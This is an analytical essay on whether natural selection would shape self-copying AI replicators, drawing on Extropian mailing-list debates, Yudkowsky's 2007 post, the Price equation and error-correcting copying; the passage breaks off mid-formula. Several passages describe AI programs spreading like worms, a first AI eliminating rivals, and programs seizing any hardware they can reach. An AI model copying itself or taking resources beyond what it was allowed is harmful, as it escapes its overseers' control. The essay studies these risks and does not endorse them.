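# Would natural selection act on postbiological AI replicators competing for limited resources?

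## What is the dispute, and what does natural selection require?

Natural selection is change in a population that occurs because heritable differences make some types leave more copies than others. Charles Darwin proposed it to explain living things, but the definition doesn't require cells or DNA. Since the 1990s, writers on the future of technology have argued over whether it would also act on artificial minds that can copy themselves. Such minds would be postbiological, meaning that they run on engineered hardware rather than on the chemistry of living cells. They would also be replicators, which are things that copy themselves or are copied by others, and that pass on their features to the copies. They would share a finite supply of matter and energy. Some writers hold that selection would therefore shape these minds as it shaped bacteria and mammals. Others hold that minds able to copy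 themselves exactly, and to change themselves only as they choose, would not be subject to it.

### The exchange of September 2000

Both positions appear in a few lines of email in one thread on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for transhumanists (people who hope to use technology to outgrow the limits of human biology). In *Re: Why would AI want to be friendly?*, sent on 27 September 2000, Eugene Leitl (2000) expected the first AI to establish itself on the internet to spread mutated copies of itself across the network like a worm. Because copying takes far less time than adding new computers, the copies would run short of room at once, and the less fit would perish.

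Samantha Atkins, another member of the list, suggested that "survival of the fittest" and eating might not matter at all for a sufficiently postbiological being. Leitl answered, "Not if postbiological critters will replicate imperfectly in face of limited resources," which he called a rather safe bet. Atkins (2000) replied on 28 September that she imagined their replication could be "as perfect as desired and as mutable as desired".

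The exchange contains little more than this, and each side leaves a lot out. Leitl claimed that selection follows if copying is imperfect and resources are limited, but he gave no argument in that message that these conditions hold. A day later J. R. Molloy objected that replication is a biological function, so nothing postbiological could do it. Leitl replied that by "postbiological" he meant only the absence of self-assembled biopolymers, with the same principles at work on a different substrate. He added that imperfection and scarcity both arguably follow from replication itself, given the constraints of the physical world, but he did not show how. Scarcity is easy to derive, since a replicator that kept doubling would outnumber the atoms of the observable universe (roughly 10^80) after 266 doublings. Imperfection is harder. Physics may well rule out an error rate of exactly zero, but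 Atkins needs only a rate so low that no error that matters occurs while the population lasts.

Atkins's claim is about what such beings could do. "As desired" doesn't specify whose desire is meant. Even if every replicator could copy itself exactly, some might prefer to alter their copies. She gave no reason why all of them should make the same choice, or why the exact copiers should compete successfully with the rest. She also granted part of the other premise, since copies can multiply faster than anyone can gather matter and energy for them. She ended by asking whether there was hope for a more cooperative pattern, or whether local groups cooperate only to compete with other groups. Four days later, she was still unwilling to believe that a single-minded survival of the fittest is the best that superintelligent beings could come up with.

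Leitl held his position. Molloy (2000), in *Re: "the species' immune system"*, quoted a passage on 5 October in which Leitl challenged anyone hoping to escape Darwinian selection to prove that imperfect replication under limited resources does not always apply, or to produce a higher principle that confers more fitness. The demand is fair on scarcity but less fair on copying, because how many errors a machine makes is an engineering question, and Leitl had offered a bet on the answer without evidence.

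### Three conditions, and where scarcity comes in

The usual list of conditions for natural selection comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin's *The Units of Selection* (1970), and writers on AI have since adopted it. The members of a population must differ from one another (variation), offspring must tend to share their parents' differences (heritability), and the different types must leave different numbers of offspring (differences in fitness).

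A replicator's fitness is the number of working copies it is expected to leave, relative to its rivals. The number it actually leaves also depends on chance. Suppose a fire destroys one of two data centres, and most of the programs in it happened to belong to one type. The mix of programs has changed, but nothing about that type made it more likely to burn. Biologists call this drift, which is change through chance or through copying errors that selection neither spreads nor removes. A population of replicators can drift a long way without selection, so evidence that a population of programs has changed is not by itself evidence for Leitl's position.

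Lewontin's conditions also don't specify what the individuals are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* describes the philosopher David Hull's distinction between the replicator, which produces copies of itself, and the "interactor", which interacts as a whole with its environment and so causes some replicators to be copied more than others. For a software agent, the replicator might be a file of code and the interactor a running process that uses memory and electricity. The interactor might equally be a firm made of a thousand such processes, and neither the replicator nor the interactor needs to want copies for selection to act.

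Limited resources are not among the three conditions, although Leitl made them half of his premise. Anders Sandberg (1997), in *Re: Future Technologies of Death*, had already noted that if resources are unlimited, nothing need kill the unfit, because their fitter relatives will out-breed them anyway. The same is true in the standard model of selection and mutation that the neuroscientist Kenneth Harris (2026) reviews in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* before building his own. In the standard model, resource limits may change the size of the population, but the proportions of the types depend only on how fast each reproduces and how its offspring mutate.

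Suppose there are 50 programs of type A and 50 of type B, and in each round every A becomes three while every B stays one. With unlimited hardware, there are 150 As and 50 Bs after one round, so the share of A has risen from 50 to 75 per cent even though every B is still running. If the hardware can hold only 100 programs, and the excess programs are deleted at random regardless of type, the expected share of A is again 75 per cent, but about 25 Bs have been deleted. After five rounds, the expected ratio of As to Bs is 243 to 1 in both cases. All 50 Bs are still running on the unlimited hardware, but there is probably no B left on the limited hardware.

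So when resources are scarce, replicators that would otherwise only be outnumbered die out. Scarcity may also change which traits are advantageous, since a program that runs in half the memory, or takes memory from its neighbours, gains little where memory is plentiful. But scarcity does not create selection. When Atkins conceded that resources would run short, she conceded that any selection would be lethal, but whether selection would occur still depended on the other requirements.

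### The Price equation

Lewontin's conditions tell us whether selection acts, and not how much. For that there is the Price equation, which the geneticist George Price published in its general form in 1972. Joseph Henrich (2003), an anthropologist who extends it to culture, presents it as a very general statement about any evolutionary system, so it does not presuppose genes. It splits the change in a population's average trait into two parts. One part is the covariance between the trait and relative fitness: how far the types with more of the trait are also the types that leave more copies. The other is the average difference between parents and their own copies, with the most prolific parents counting most. In the notation that Harris uses, slightly shortened:

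$$\Delta \bar z = \operatorname{Cov}\!\left(\frac{f}{\bar f},\, z\right) + \sum_n x_n^{\text{sel}}\,(z'_n - z_n)$$

Here $z_n$ is the trait value of type $n$, and $\bar z$ is the population average. The fitness of a type is $f$, and $\bar f$ is the mean fitness. The weight $x_n^{\text{sel}}$ is the share of all new copies that have a parent of type $n$, and $z'_n$ is the average trait value among those copies. Let the trait be "belongs to type A", worth 1 for an A and 0 for a B, and let one in ten copies of an A now come out as a B:

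- Start: half the programs are As, so $\bar z = 0.50$. An A leaves 3 copies, a B leaves 1, and the mean is 2.
- Selection: As are the parents of 150 of the 200 copies, so the first term is $0.75 - 0.50 = +0.25$.
- Copying: a tenth of those copies have changed type, so the second term is $0.75 \times (-0.10) = -0.075$, and the new average is $0.675$.

When copying is exact, the second term is zero. If the trait is fitness itself, the equation then reduces to a version of Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem, in which mean fitness rises each round by the variance in fitness divided by the mean. In the example, the rise is 1 divided by 2, which takes mean fitness from 2 to 2.5. With mutation, mean fitness is no longer guaranteed to rise. Harris points out that most mutations in living things reduce fitness, so selection and mutation push in opposite directions and the population settles short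 of the best type.

Set against the argument of 2000, the equation puts "replicate imperfectly" in an odd place. Copying errors belong to the second term, while selection is the first. Errors matter to selection only in a roundabout way, as a source of the differences on which it acts. (Drift through sheer luck appears in neither term here, because $f$ stands for expected copies and not for the number that actually turn up.)

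### Three claims in one

People who say that postbiological minds "will evolve" may mean that some types will outgrow others, that complex adaptations will accumulate, or that the survivors will be selfish. Each claim requires different evidence, but both sides of the dispute tend to shift between them.

One group of replicators can outgrow the others if it has a heritable advantage in copying rate, and that advantage needs to arise only once. A commenter under a 2007 blog post by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the good example of self-replicating nanobots that carry a separate circuit to shut off replication. If a copying error disables the circuit in one nanobot, its offspring inherit the fault and multiply without limit. This single step of selection produces a disaster even though nothing complex has evolved.

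The post itself, Yudkowsky (2007), *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, is about the second claim, cumulative adaptation, the build-up of complex, useful features over many rounds of variation and selection. Yudkowsky argued that competition between replicators for limited resources is not enough to produce it. He argued that it also requires substantial variation in characteristics and in reproduction, a persistent correlation between the two, faithful inheritance over long spans, and the frequent birth of a significant fraction of the population, all sustained over many iterations. In his example, a gene with a 3 per cent advantage takes 768 generations to spread, and a second gene that depends on it can start to spread only afterwards. DNA is copied accurately enough for this, with only about one error per hundred million bases per generation. Corporations compete, die and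 occasionally spin off new companies, but these resemble their parents so loosely that the effects of selection are lost within a few generations.

Yudkowsky also asked how much selection pressure there would be, meaning how strongly differences in a trait correlate with differences in fitness. If a nanodevice copies itself every 1,000 seconds and a variant takes 999.99999 seconds, the variant would need about 3,200 years of unbroken doubling to double its numbers relative to the original. But at that pace, it takes only three days to complete the 266 doublings that exhaust the atoms of the visible universe. Once the matter is used up, new devices can be made only when old ones die, which is why he counted frequent death among the things evolution needs.

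Yudkowsky was attacking Perry Metzger's comparison of selection with gravitation. Metzger had already answered an earlier version of the list in an email exchange of January 2004. In *Re: Darwinian dynamics unlikely to apply to superintelligence*, Metzger (2004) replied that slight advantages add up like compound interest, and that breeders have transformed animals within a dozen generations. The first point is right given enough rounds, since a 3 per cent edge multiplies a type's relative numbers about nineteenfold in a hundred rounds. The second is weaker evidence than he wanted, because breeders work largely by sorting differences that the animals already carry, which is outgrowing rather than the slow assembly of something new. Metzger also thought that a correlation between heritable traits and fitness would matter less in future, because minds would design their descendants. By the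 Price equation, this cannot be right about selection, because without covariance between trait and fitness the selection term is zero and any remaining change comes from the designers.

Leitl required imperfect copying, but cumulative adaptation requires very accurate copying, a tension that neither Leitl nor Atkins mentioned. Too many errors degrade improvements before later changes can build on them. Without any errors or redesign, however, selection can only sort existing types.

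The mailing list cared about the third claim, that the survivors will be selfish, as the thread's title shows. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich (2025) mention an origin in natural selection as the natural answer to why a superior intelligence might want to dominate people. The list members conflated the two questions. Leitl explained that AIs would have to compete and die, and was baffled when Molloy (2000), in the same thread, took this to mean that they would be very friendly towards each other, since they would be competing for mates.

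The claim that the most common replicators will be "selfish" has two possible meanings. If "selfish" means only that they have features that help them spread, the claim is close to a tautology. If it means that they disregard everyone else's interests, the claim is about which traits are associated with fitness, and that depends on the environment. In Yudkowsky's example, a gene that saves its whole species from extinction does not become more common by doing so, because it helps its rivals just as much. But where people decide which programs get hardware, as they do in Harris's model, being helpful or convincingly appearing helpful could raise a program's fitness.

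All three claims draw on the same four premises, though not equally:

1. Copying goes wrong often enough, and in ways that matter enough, to keep supplying heritable differences. Leitl took this for granted and Atkins denied it.
2. Deliberate redesign does not take selection's place. Directed variation, meaning changes that an intelligent designer (possibly the replicator itself) makes on purpose, might leave selection nothing to do, or might hand it far larger differences than mutation ever could.
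3. Resources stay scarce, so that the types which fall behind die out, and yet places keep coming free, so that there are many generations.
4. There are rivals. Leitl himself granted that evolution needs a population and cannot happen to a single individual. He also expected, as Leitl had written a few days earlier, that one self-improving AI would first wipe out all other contestants and only then branch into many kinds. He did not explain why it would branch.

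## Does perfect copying end selection?

Atkins imagined beings that could copy themselves as perfectly as they wished. Whether this would exempt them from natural selection depends on how many types exist when the copying starts. If there is only one type, there is nothing to select. If several types copy at different speeds, the fastest replaces the others, and then selection stops. It can resume only if new differences appear, through copying errors or in some other way. This follows from the two terms of the Price equation, one for selection and one for copying.

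### One type, several types, and copying with errors

Suppose every program in a population is an exact copy of one original. Any inherited feature then has the same value in all of them, so it can't covary with fitness, and the selection term is zero. The copying term is also zero because the copies match their parents, so the feature's average value stays the same as long as copying remains exact. Some programs will still do better than others because they happen to run on faster machines or because a power cut destroys their neighbours. This luck affects how many copies there are and where they run, but it doesn't change their inherited features.

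Learning complicates this. Copies made from one master file all start in the same state, without anything their parents learned. If each copy is instead a snapshot of its parent's current state, including its memories, perfect copying passes on everything the parent has learned. Two snapshots with different experiences can then found two different types without any copying errors. Atkins didn't say which kind of copying she had in mind, and only copying from a master file would keep a population of learning minds to one type.

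If several types each copy themselves exactly, Fisher's theorem applies, and mean fitness rises as long as their fitness varies. Harris points out that when the rise stops, the only survivors belong to the type that was fittest in the original population, or to several types if they tied for fittest. Selection among exact copiers therefore cannot produce a type fitter than the best one present at the start.

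A hypothetical data centre has room for a million programs of two types, F (fast) and S (slow), which both copy themselves exactly. Each period, the number of Fs grows by 10 per cent and the number of Ss by 5 per cent, and then the operator randomly deletes just enough programs to bring the total back to a million. F starts with 10,000 programs, or 1 per cent. After one period of growth there are 11,000 Fs and 1,039,500 Ss, so F's share has risen to about 1.05 per cent. Random deletion does not change that share on average.

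The ratio of Fs to Ss grows by a factor of 1.10/1.05 each period, or about 1.048. For F to get from 1 to 99 per cent, the ratio has to go from 1:99 to 99:1, which is a factor of 9,801. The time this takes is

$$t = \frac{\ln 9801}{\ln(1.10/1.05)} \approx \frac{9.190}{0.04652} \approx 197.6$$

F therefore passes 99 per cent in period 198.

| Period | F's share | Gain in F's share over the next period | Mean growth rate |
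|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.05 points | 5.05% |
| 50 | 9.4% | 0.40 points | 5.47% |
| 100 | 51.4% | 1.16 points | 7.57% |
| 150 | 91.6% | 0.35 points | 9.58% |
| 198 | 99.0% | 0.04 points | 9.95% |

Selection is fastest when the two types are about equally common, because the variance is greatest then, and it slows to almost nothing as F takes over. It continues after F reaches 99 per cent, since about 10,000 Ss remain. The expected number of Ss falls below one after about 396 periods, and from then on the population is like one that started with a single type. Competition for places is fiercer than it was at the start, since the operator now has to delete one program in 11 each period instead of one in 21. But the deletions no longer change the mix of types, so selection has ended even though replicators still compete for limited resources.

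This result depends on the model's assumption that the fitness of each type is constant. Suppose F can take memory from S, S can take it from a third type, and the third type can take it from F. Each type then does well when the type it takes from is common, and the three could replace one another in turn for a very long time, even with perfect copying. Selection would continue, but it would only change how common the existing designs were. A change in the environment could also alter which type is best. If electricity became expensive after F had taken over, S could not return, even if it used less electricity than F.

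Copying errors can raise mean growth above the limit set by the original types. Suppose an error in the population of Fs produces one program whose numbers grow by 12 per cent per period. If chance deletion doesn't remove it early, its descendants make up 99 per cent of the population after about 1,020 periods. Mean growth is then close to 12 per cent, which selection between F and S alone could not have achieved. Further errors might produce further improvements, which is what biologists mean when they call mutation the raw material of adaptation.

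Most errors do harm, however, and too many can undo the effects of selection. If 1 per cent of the Fs turn into Ss each period, F's share settles at 78 per cent. If more than about 4.5 per cent do, F disappears, because it loses more through errors than it gains by copying faster.

Errors can even reverse the outcome of the race. Harris reviews a model in which errors shift each copy at random away from its parent's design, in $d$ separate dimensions. Let $\sigma$ be the typical size of a shift, and let $s$ measure how far a design can stray from the best one before its fitness drops substantially. The long-run growth factor of a group clustered around a good design is then

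$$\lambda = f_{\max}\left(\frac{2}{2+\nu+\sqrt{\nu^2+4\nu}}\right)^{d/2}, \qquad \nu=\frac{\sigma^2}{s^2}$$

where $f_{\max}$ is the growth factor of the best design in the group. Suppose that there are two dimensions. Let F be a delicate design, for which a typical error is a tenth of $s$, and let S be a robust one, for which it is a hundredth. F's growth factor falls from 1.10 to 0.995, while S's falls only from 1.05 to 1.04. The Fs now shrink in number before the operator deletes anything, and S takes over. Biologists call this the survival of the flattest, because a broad, low peak of fitness beats a tall, narrow one. According to Harris, experiments with viruses have confirmed the prediction. So if postbiological replicators did copy themselves imperfectly, as Leitl expected, the winners might be the types that tolerate errors best. With perfect copying, robustness to copying errors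 would be worth nothing.

### Yudkowsky's argument of 2007

Yudkowsky suggested in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* that well-designed machines might face almost no selection pressure.

His main reason is that the selection term is a covariance and not a correlation. A trait can predict fitness very well even if fitness hardly varies. Yudkowsky's illustration was a quantity that ranges from 0 to 9 and is highly predictive of another that ranges only from 50.0001 to 50.0009. (He defined correlation as covariance divided by variance. The correct divisor is the product of the two standard deviations, but the point survives.)

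Suppose ten equally common types have trait values from 0 to 9, and the number of copies each leaves rises linearly with the trait value, from 50.0001 to 50.0009. The correlation between trait and fitness is 1, the highest possible, but the average trait value rises by only about 0.000015 per generation. At that pace, it would take 68,000 generations to rise by one point. If the number of copies ranged from 1 to 10 instead, the correlation would still be 1, but the average would rise by 1.5 points in one generation.

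Yudkowsky applied this to nanodevices that copy themselves. The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, had suggested that designers encrypt the instructions for building such devices so that changing a single bit scrambles the whole decrypted text. A copying error would then produce a device that doesn't work rather than one that works slightly differently. Mistakes during assembly wouldn't accumulate either, because each device passes on the original encrypted instructions, not a description of its own body. This would be a deliberate attempt to keep the population to one type. Superintelligent software might also be kept to one type, since error-correcting codes need little extra memory, as a commenter in the Alignment Forum thread *intelligence or evolution* pointed out.

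Another reader of the 2007 post doubted that anyone would stick to encryption. Decrypting the instructions takes work, and a device that can't change can't adapt to new conditions, so this reader expected people to end up building devices that do evolve. The two-type example gives some support to the point about work. If skipping decryption made copying 1 per cent faster per period, an unencrypted type would need only about 920 periods to go from 1 to 99 per cent. An encrypted device can't become an unencrypted one by accident, so somebody would first have to build the rival, but nothing in the scheme prevents designers who don't adopt it from doing so.

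Yudkowsky allowed for one kind of heritable error that encryption wouldn't stop, which he compared to a prion, a misfolded protein that causes other proteins to misfold. A robot arm might fail to place a certain atom and so build an offspring whose arm has the same fault, even though the instructions never change. He thought such a fault would rarely speed up copying much. He illustrated this with his example of a device that copies itself every 999.99999 seconds instead of every 1,000. If both kinds kept doubling until they had used up the atoms of the visible universe, the ratio of variants to originals would have risen by only about two parts in a million.

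The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends almost entirely on the number Yudkowsky picked. If the variant copied itself every 900 seconds, and one device of each kind started at the same time, the variants would outnumber the originals by about 100 million to one when the atoms ran out. A tiny gain is a reasonable guess for a robot arm with one atom missing. But in software, one number might set how long a program waits between copies, and changing that number could double its speed. Yudkowsky was right that small differences in fitness produce weak selection, but he gave no general reason to expect the differences to be small.

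His other argument concerns information, measured in bits, where one bit rules out half the possibilities. In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, a post from earlier in the same month, Yudkowsky estimated that selection among mammals supplies roughly one bit per generation, shared across all the variants under selection in the gene pool. The estimate starts from the fraction of offspring that survive. If two parents have 16 children and only two survive, one child in eight survives, which corresponds to three bits. Intelligent designers aren't limited in this way. Yudkowsky thought that in corporations, people propose changes that take a thousand bits to specify, and that whether the firm then goes bankrupt adds only a handful more.

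The figure of one bit per generation is uncertain. *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)*, a wiki page by Yudkowsky and others, reports that computer simulations did not support the mathematics of the earlier post, which had put a limit of about 25 megabytes on the meaningful information in the human genome. According to the page, some speed limit is still probable.

Exact copiers, though, face a limit that doesn't depend on that mathematics: with constant fitness, selection can at most pick out one of the types present at the start. Picking F out of a population in which it has a 1 per cent share supplies $\log_2 100$, or about 6.6 bits, of information and takes hundreds of periods. Even if all million programs in the data centre were different at the start, selection could supply only about 20 bits before it ran out of differences, which is far too little to build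 anything complicated. Exact copying, with no redesign and no other source of novelty, therefore rules out cumulative adaptation.

Those few bits can still be important. Suppose that designers have built two complicated programs, one that uses only the hardware its operator assigns to it, and one that uses any hardware it can reach. A single bit decides which of them fills the data centre. Yudkowsky compared the bankruptcy of badly run firms to the early death of some stars. We see fewer short-lived stars, but a long-lived star doesn't pass on its longevity, so no star ever acquires machinery that helps it burn longer. Programs that copy themselves exactly do pass on whatever helped them survive. The small number of bits is a good reason to doubt that selection would design postbiological minds, but selection could still favour some existing designs over others.

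### The exchange with Metzger in 2004

In the exchange of 2004, which took place on the SL4 mailing list, Metzger went through Yudkowsky's earlier list of conditions line by line.

Yudkowsky began by adding frequent death, which frees up resources. Metzger replied that many single-celled organisms have no appreciable limit to their lifespans and still evolve. This confuses dying with ageing. A bacterium that never ages can still starve or be eaten, and in a population of constant size, one bacterium has to die for every new one that appears. But Metzger's objection has some merit, because selection requires births. In an expanding population, fast copiers can outgrow slow ones while everybody survives, and deaths matter only once resources have run out. In his 2007 list, Yudkowsky replaced frequent death with frequent births.

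The death rate then determines how fast selection can go. Suppose the data centre's operator deletes only one program in a thousand each period, and F and S fill the empty places in proportion to their numbers and copying speeds. F needs about 13,800 periods to go from 1 to 99 per cent, compared with 198 before. If no programs are deleted, it never reaches 99 per cent. This is why Yudkowsky proposed in 2007 to count generations by the fraction of the population that is new, so that a thousand years without a birth would count as no generations.

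Metzger also expected death to remain frequent because poorly prepared beings would run into better prepared ones. He may be right, but this assumes that the better prepared will attack and that the others will have no protection, which is much of what Atkins was questioning. He didn't need that assumption for software. One of Yudkowsky's readers in 2007 worried more about evolution in the software of nanobots than in their hardware, because software copies itself so quickly and accurately. Software is also easy to destroy. Overwriting a program takes a fraction of a second and immediately frees the machine for another, so programs could come and go every day on hardware that lasts for millions of years.

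Metzger responded to Yudkowsky's demand for competing types with heritable characteristics by saying that any change at all creates several classes of competitors. This is true only if the change passes to the copies. Later in the message, he argued that evolution doesn't require genes or literal inheritance, and gave companies, societies and investment strategies as examples. He was right that it doesn't require genes, but offspring do have to resemble their parents in some way, and how closely matters enormously.

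Suppose that selection among the parents raises the average of some trait by one point in every generation, and that children keep a fraction $h$ of their parents' distance from the original average. In the long run, the average among newborns settles at

$$\frac{h}{1-h}$$

points above where it started. If $h$ is one half, it never rises by more than one point, however many generations pass. If $h$ is 0.9, the ceiling is nine points. If $h$ is 1, as with exact copying, there is no ceiling, and the average goes on rising until the variation runs out. This is the arithmetic behind Yudkowsky's claim that corporations hardly evolve. He added that even if they copied themselves with digital accuracy, they would have gone through ten generations at most.

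Some readers of the 2007 post defended the idea of corporate evolution better than Metzger had. One observed that firms pass on documents, business methods and computer programs, often as exact digital copies. Another cited *The Origin of Wealth*, in which Eric Beinhocker argues that selection acts on business plans rather than on the firms that carry them out. A third reader doubted that people copy one another's concepts accurately enough. Software agents are a much easier case than firms, since a computer can copy all their code and stored data bit for bit. Metzger's conclusion about heritability was therefore right for the artificial minds under discussion, even though his examples were bad.

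Metzger's answer on variation is weaker. Yudkowsky wanted substantial variation, and Metzger replied that a little at the start would do and that more would arise with time. A little is enough for a takeover, as the example of F and S shows. But more will arise only if copies go wrong or somebody changes them, and exact copiers by definition make no errors. Metzger also said that differences in experience might be enough to give some beings an advantage. This is a better argument because it doesn't require copying errors. It works for minds that copy themselves as snapshots, but not for minds that always start from the same master file.

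Metzger offered his "compound interest effect" in answer to another demand, for substantial differences in reproductive fitness. The time compounding takes depends on the size of the advantage. F's advantage of nearly 5 per cent takes it from 1 to 99 per cent in 198 periods, while an advantage of 0.1 per cent would take about 9,200. An advantage compounds only while there are births, and Yudkowsky's slightly faster nanodevice would run out of atoms long before its advantage mattered.

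Chance is another obstacle, since a new advantage usually starts with one individual. Yudkowsky cites a rule from population genetics that a beneficial mutation's probability of spreading through the whole population is about twice its advantage. That gives 6 per cent for an advantage of 3 per cent, but only 0.2 per cent for an advantage of 0.1 per cent, so 499 out of 500 of these smaller improvements would vanish before they had spread far. The rule is for organisms. Programs that rarely die would lose fewer of their improvements, but there would also be fewer births for selection to act on. Chance hardly matters for a type that is already common, like F with its 10,000 programs, and Metzger's analogy is a good one in that case.

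When Yudkowsky required many generations, Metzger reasonably asked how many, since breeders had needed so few. Yudkowsky never gave him a number. The number of generations means little unless we also know how strong selection is in each. A breeder who keeps one animal in ten supplies about 3.3 bits per generation, or 40 in a dozen generations, while F's takeover supplies 6.6 bits in several hundred periods. A few generations can therefore be enough if selection is as severe as a breeder's. Metzger's evidence doesn't show whether selection in a postbiological environment would be that severe.

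Yudkowsky had also written that natural selection uses up the variation it acts on. Metzger objected that he saw billions of species in the real world. Yudkowsky was right about selection by itself, as F's takeover shows. Many species remain because mutation keeps supplying new differences, and because a whale and an oak tree don't compete for the same places. The diversity of life shows that something replaces the variation selection uses up, but whether anything would do so in a population of perfect copiers is an open question. Yudkowsky's closing list of conditions in 2007 requires only that variation last through many iterations. A summary of the post in *[SEQ RERUN] No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, from 2011, explicitly adds "continuing sources of new variation" to the conditions.

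Metzger eventually accepted that intelligence would guide much of the change in future designs, but insisted that competition would still temper it. By then, neither he nor Yudkowsky was really discussing perfect copying. Yudkowsky expected intelligence to make selection too slow to matter, while Metzger expected it to keep producing new competitors for selection to act on.

### When nobody dies

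Running out of resources can end selection if every replicator's holdings are secure. Leitl and Metzger, by contrast, both counted limited resources among the things that make selection unavoidable.

Suppose that every program owns the hardware it runs on, that nobody can take it away, that no program ever dies, and that each copy needs a fixed amount of hardware. A program can then copy itself only by claiming unclaimed hardware. While some remains, types that copy faster become more common relative to slower ones. Once all the hardware is claimed, copying stops and each type keeps the share it has reached.

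How far selection gets depends on how much there was to claim. Let F and S start with 10,000 and 990,000 programs again, growing by 10 and 5 per cent per period, but this time with no deletions and a limited stock of hardware:

| Total hardware, compared with what is in use at the start | Periods until it is full | F's final share | Growth in the number of Ss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 46 | 8% | 9-fold |
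| 1,000 times | 117 | 70% | 300-fold |
| 1 million times | 193 | 99% | 12,000-fold |

With ten times the original hardware, F is still a small minority when growth stops, and it stays one permanently. With a million times as much, F ends up with about 99 per cent, as it did in the crowded data centre. The Ss died out in the data centre, but here they survive. Although F outnumbers them by about 80 to one, none of them has lost anything, and there are 12,000 times as many of them as before.

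Yudkowsky's version of this was "grey goo", a swarm of nanodevices that turns the whole Earth into copies of itself. Since diamond is more stable than protein, the devices would rarely need replacing. He thought that less than one generation might pass between the end of the Earth and the death of the Sun, and he was most frightened that nothing interesting would happen in all that time.

The commenter who described the nanobot with the broken shut-off circuit also borrowed an example from the economist Robin Hanson, in which colonisers burn up resources as they spread through space. A type of coloniser that is very rare at the start can come to dominate the frontier, even if it never becomes more complex. This is the case in the last row of the table, and it requires neither copying errors nor deaths. So even a future with secure property rights could begin with a long period of strong selection,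 lasting until everything has been claimed.

After that, the outcome depends on what "secure" means. If programs are free to sell their hardware, types that sell leave fewer copies than types that buy, and shares shift without theft or violence. Hardware also wears out. If the owner of a broken machine can replace it and restore the program that ran on it, the shares stay the same. If the replacement instead goes to whichever program copies itself onto it first, selection resumes at a rate set by how often machines fail. With one machine in a thousand failing each period, F would again need about 13,800 periods to go from 1 to 99 per cent.

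## Can digital copies be kept free of error over long times?

Atkins's engineering claim that postbiological replication could be "as perfect as desired" was close to right for faults that strike at random. A program that compares and repairs a handful of copies once a year could keep a large file free of random errors for far longer than the Earth has existed. This result does not extend to faults that hit every copy at once, or to minds that learn, because a learning mind has no fixed original to check it against.

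### Checksums and majority votes

A checksum is a short number that a program calculates from all the bits of a file. If the program repeats the calculation later and gets a different number, something has changed. With a good 256-bit checksum, an accidental change has about a 1 in 10^77 chance of leaving the number unchanged.

A checksum reveals damage but can't undo it, so repair needs another copy. If two copies disagree, the one that still matches its checksum is the good one. Without checksums, two copies aren't enough, because nothing shows which is right. With three, a program can set each bit to the value that at least two copies share.

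Let $p$ be the probability that a bit goes wrong between one repair and the next, and suppose that every bit in every copy fails independently. A vote of three gives the wrong answer if two or three copies of the bit are wrong, which has probability

$$3p^2(1-p)+p^3 \approx 3p^2$$

With five copies, at least three have to fail. There are ten ways to pick three copies out of five, so the probability is about $10p^3$.

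Suppose that a mind fills one terabyte, or $8\times10^{12}$ bits, and that $p$ is one in a million:

| Copies | Chance that a given bit comes out wrong | Expected wrong bits in the whole mind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $p = 10^{-6}$ | 8 million |
| 3 | $3p^2 = 3\times10^{-12}$ | 24 |
| 5 | $10p^3 = 10^{-17}$ | 0.00008 |
| 7 | $35p^4 = 3.5\times10^{-23}$ | 0.0000000003 |
| 9 | $126p^5 \approx 1.3\times10^{-28}$ | $10^{-15}$ |

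With yearly repairs, five copies let through one wrong bit every 12,500 years on average, and nine copies let through one every 10^15 years. More frequent repairs also help because fewer faults build up between repairs. With daily repairs, the average time between wrong bits for five copies rises to more than a billion years.

A large population makes errors more common, but not by enough to matter. Across a trillion minds with nine copies each, one wrong bit would appear about every thousand years. Two more copies of each mind would cut that rate by a factor of nearly 300,000. The number of copies needed therefore grows only with the logarithm of the population and of the time it must last.

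Error-correcting codes can also provide this protection with less memory than whole copies. A common code for computer memory adds eight check bits to every 64 bits of data, which takes an eighth more memory. It corrects any single error in the resulting block and detects any two. With the same $p$, it would leave about 320 damaged blocks in the terabyte instead of eight million wrong bits. A program could replace nearly all of those blocks from another copy.

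### Faults that strike every copy

All of this arithmetic assumes that failures are independent. In *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage* (2005), Baker, Shah and colleagues give many reasons to doubt this. They cite a six-month log of faults in a farm of 368 disk drives at Berkeley, where a single power cut caused 22 per cent of all machine restarts. They also describe a New York data centre that was destroyed on 11 September 2001. Its backup across the river took over correctly, but chaos in the streets kept staff away, and eventually the backup could not keep running unattended.

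Suppose some event has a one-in-a-million chance each year of ruining all the copies together. For the mind with nine copies, such an event is a billion times more likely than a wrong bit from independent faults, and keeping ten or even a hundred copies at the same site wouldn't help. Baker and colleagues found that extra copies achieve little unless they are also more independent, with different locations, administrators, hardware and software.

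They also warn about silent faults, citing an estimate that blocks of data go bad unnoticed five times as often as whole disks fail. If nobody reads a file for years, several copies can decay before anyone compares them. The remedy is "scrubbing", in which a program regularly reads everything and repairs any errors it finds. Disk technology has changed since 2005, but this reasoning doesn't depend on its details.

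A design flaw gets past every vote. If the original program has a bug, all the copies have the same bug, and they agree with one another perfectly. Engineers sometimes ask separate teams to write the same program in the hope that they won't make the same mistakes. For replicators, this would have an odd side effect. Several versions of a mind are several types, and if they copy at different speeds, the cure for shared bugs gives selection something to act on. (Diversity in the machines that store one master file doesn't have this drawback.)

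Hostile changes are even harder to guard against, because someone who can alter a file can usually alter a plain checksum to match. A digital signature prevents this as long as the attacker lacks the secret key, but Baker and colleagues point out that secrets tend to be lost, leaked or broken over long periods.

Finally, the checker can break. If a fault makes one program's checker accept everything, the rest of the program still works, but its copies carry whatever errors occur. If those copies inherit the faulty checker, they also pass on errors unchecked, and the result is a lineage that mutates freely. Engineers can reduce this risk by using three checkers as well as three copies, so that a broken checker spoils only one copy and the other two outvote it at the next step. The extra checkers don't help if all three share the same design flaw.

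### How much error can a replicator stand?

In the hypothetical data centre, the fast type F disappeared once more than about 4.5 per cent of its copies turned into the slow type S. In 1971, the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how such a limit depends on the length of the message a replicator copies.

Suppose that a type leaves $s$ copies for every one that its mutants leave, that its message has $L$ units, and that each unit goes wrong with probability $u$. The chance that a whole copy comes out right is $(1-u)^L$. The type therefore persists only if

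$$s(1-u)^L > 1$$

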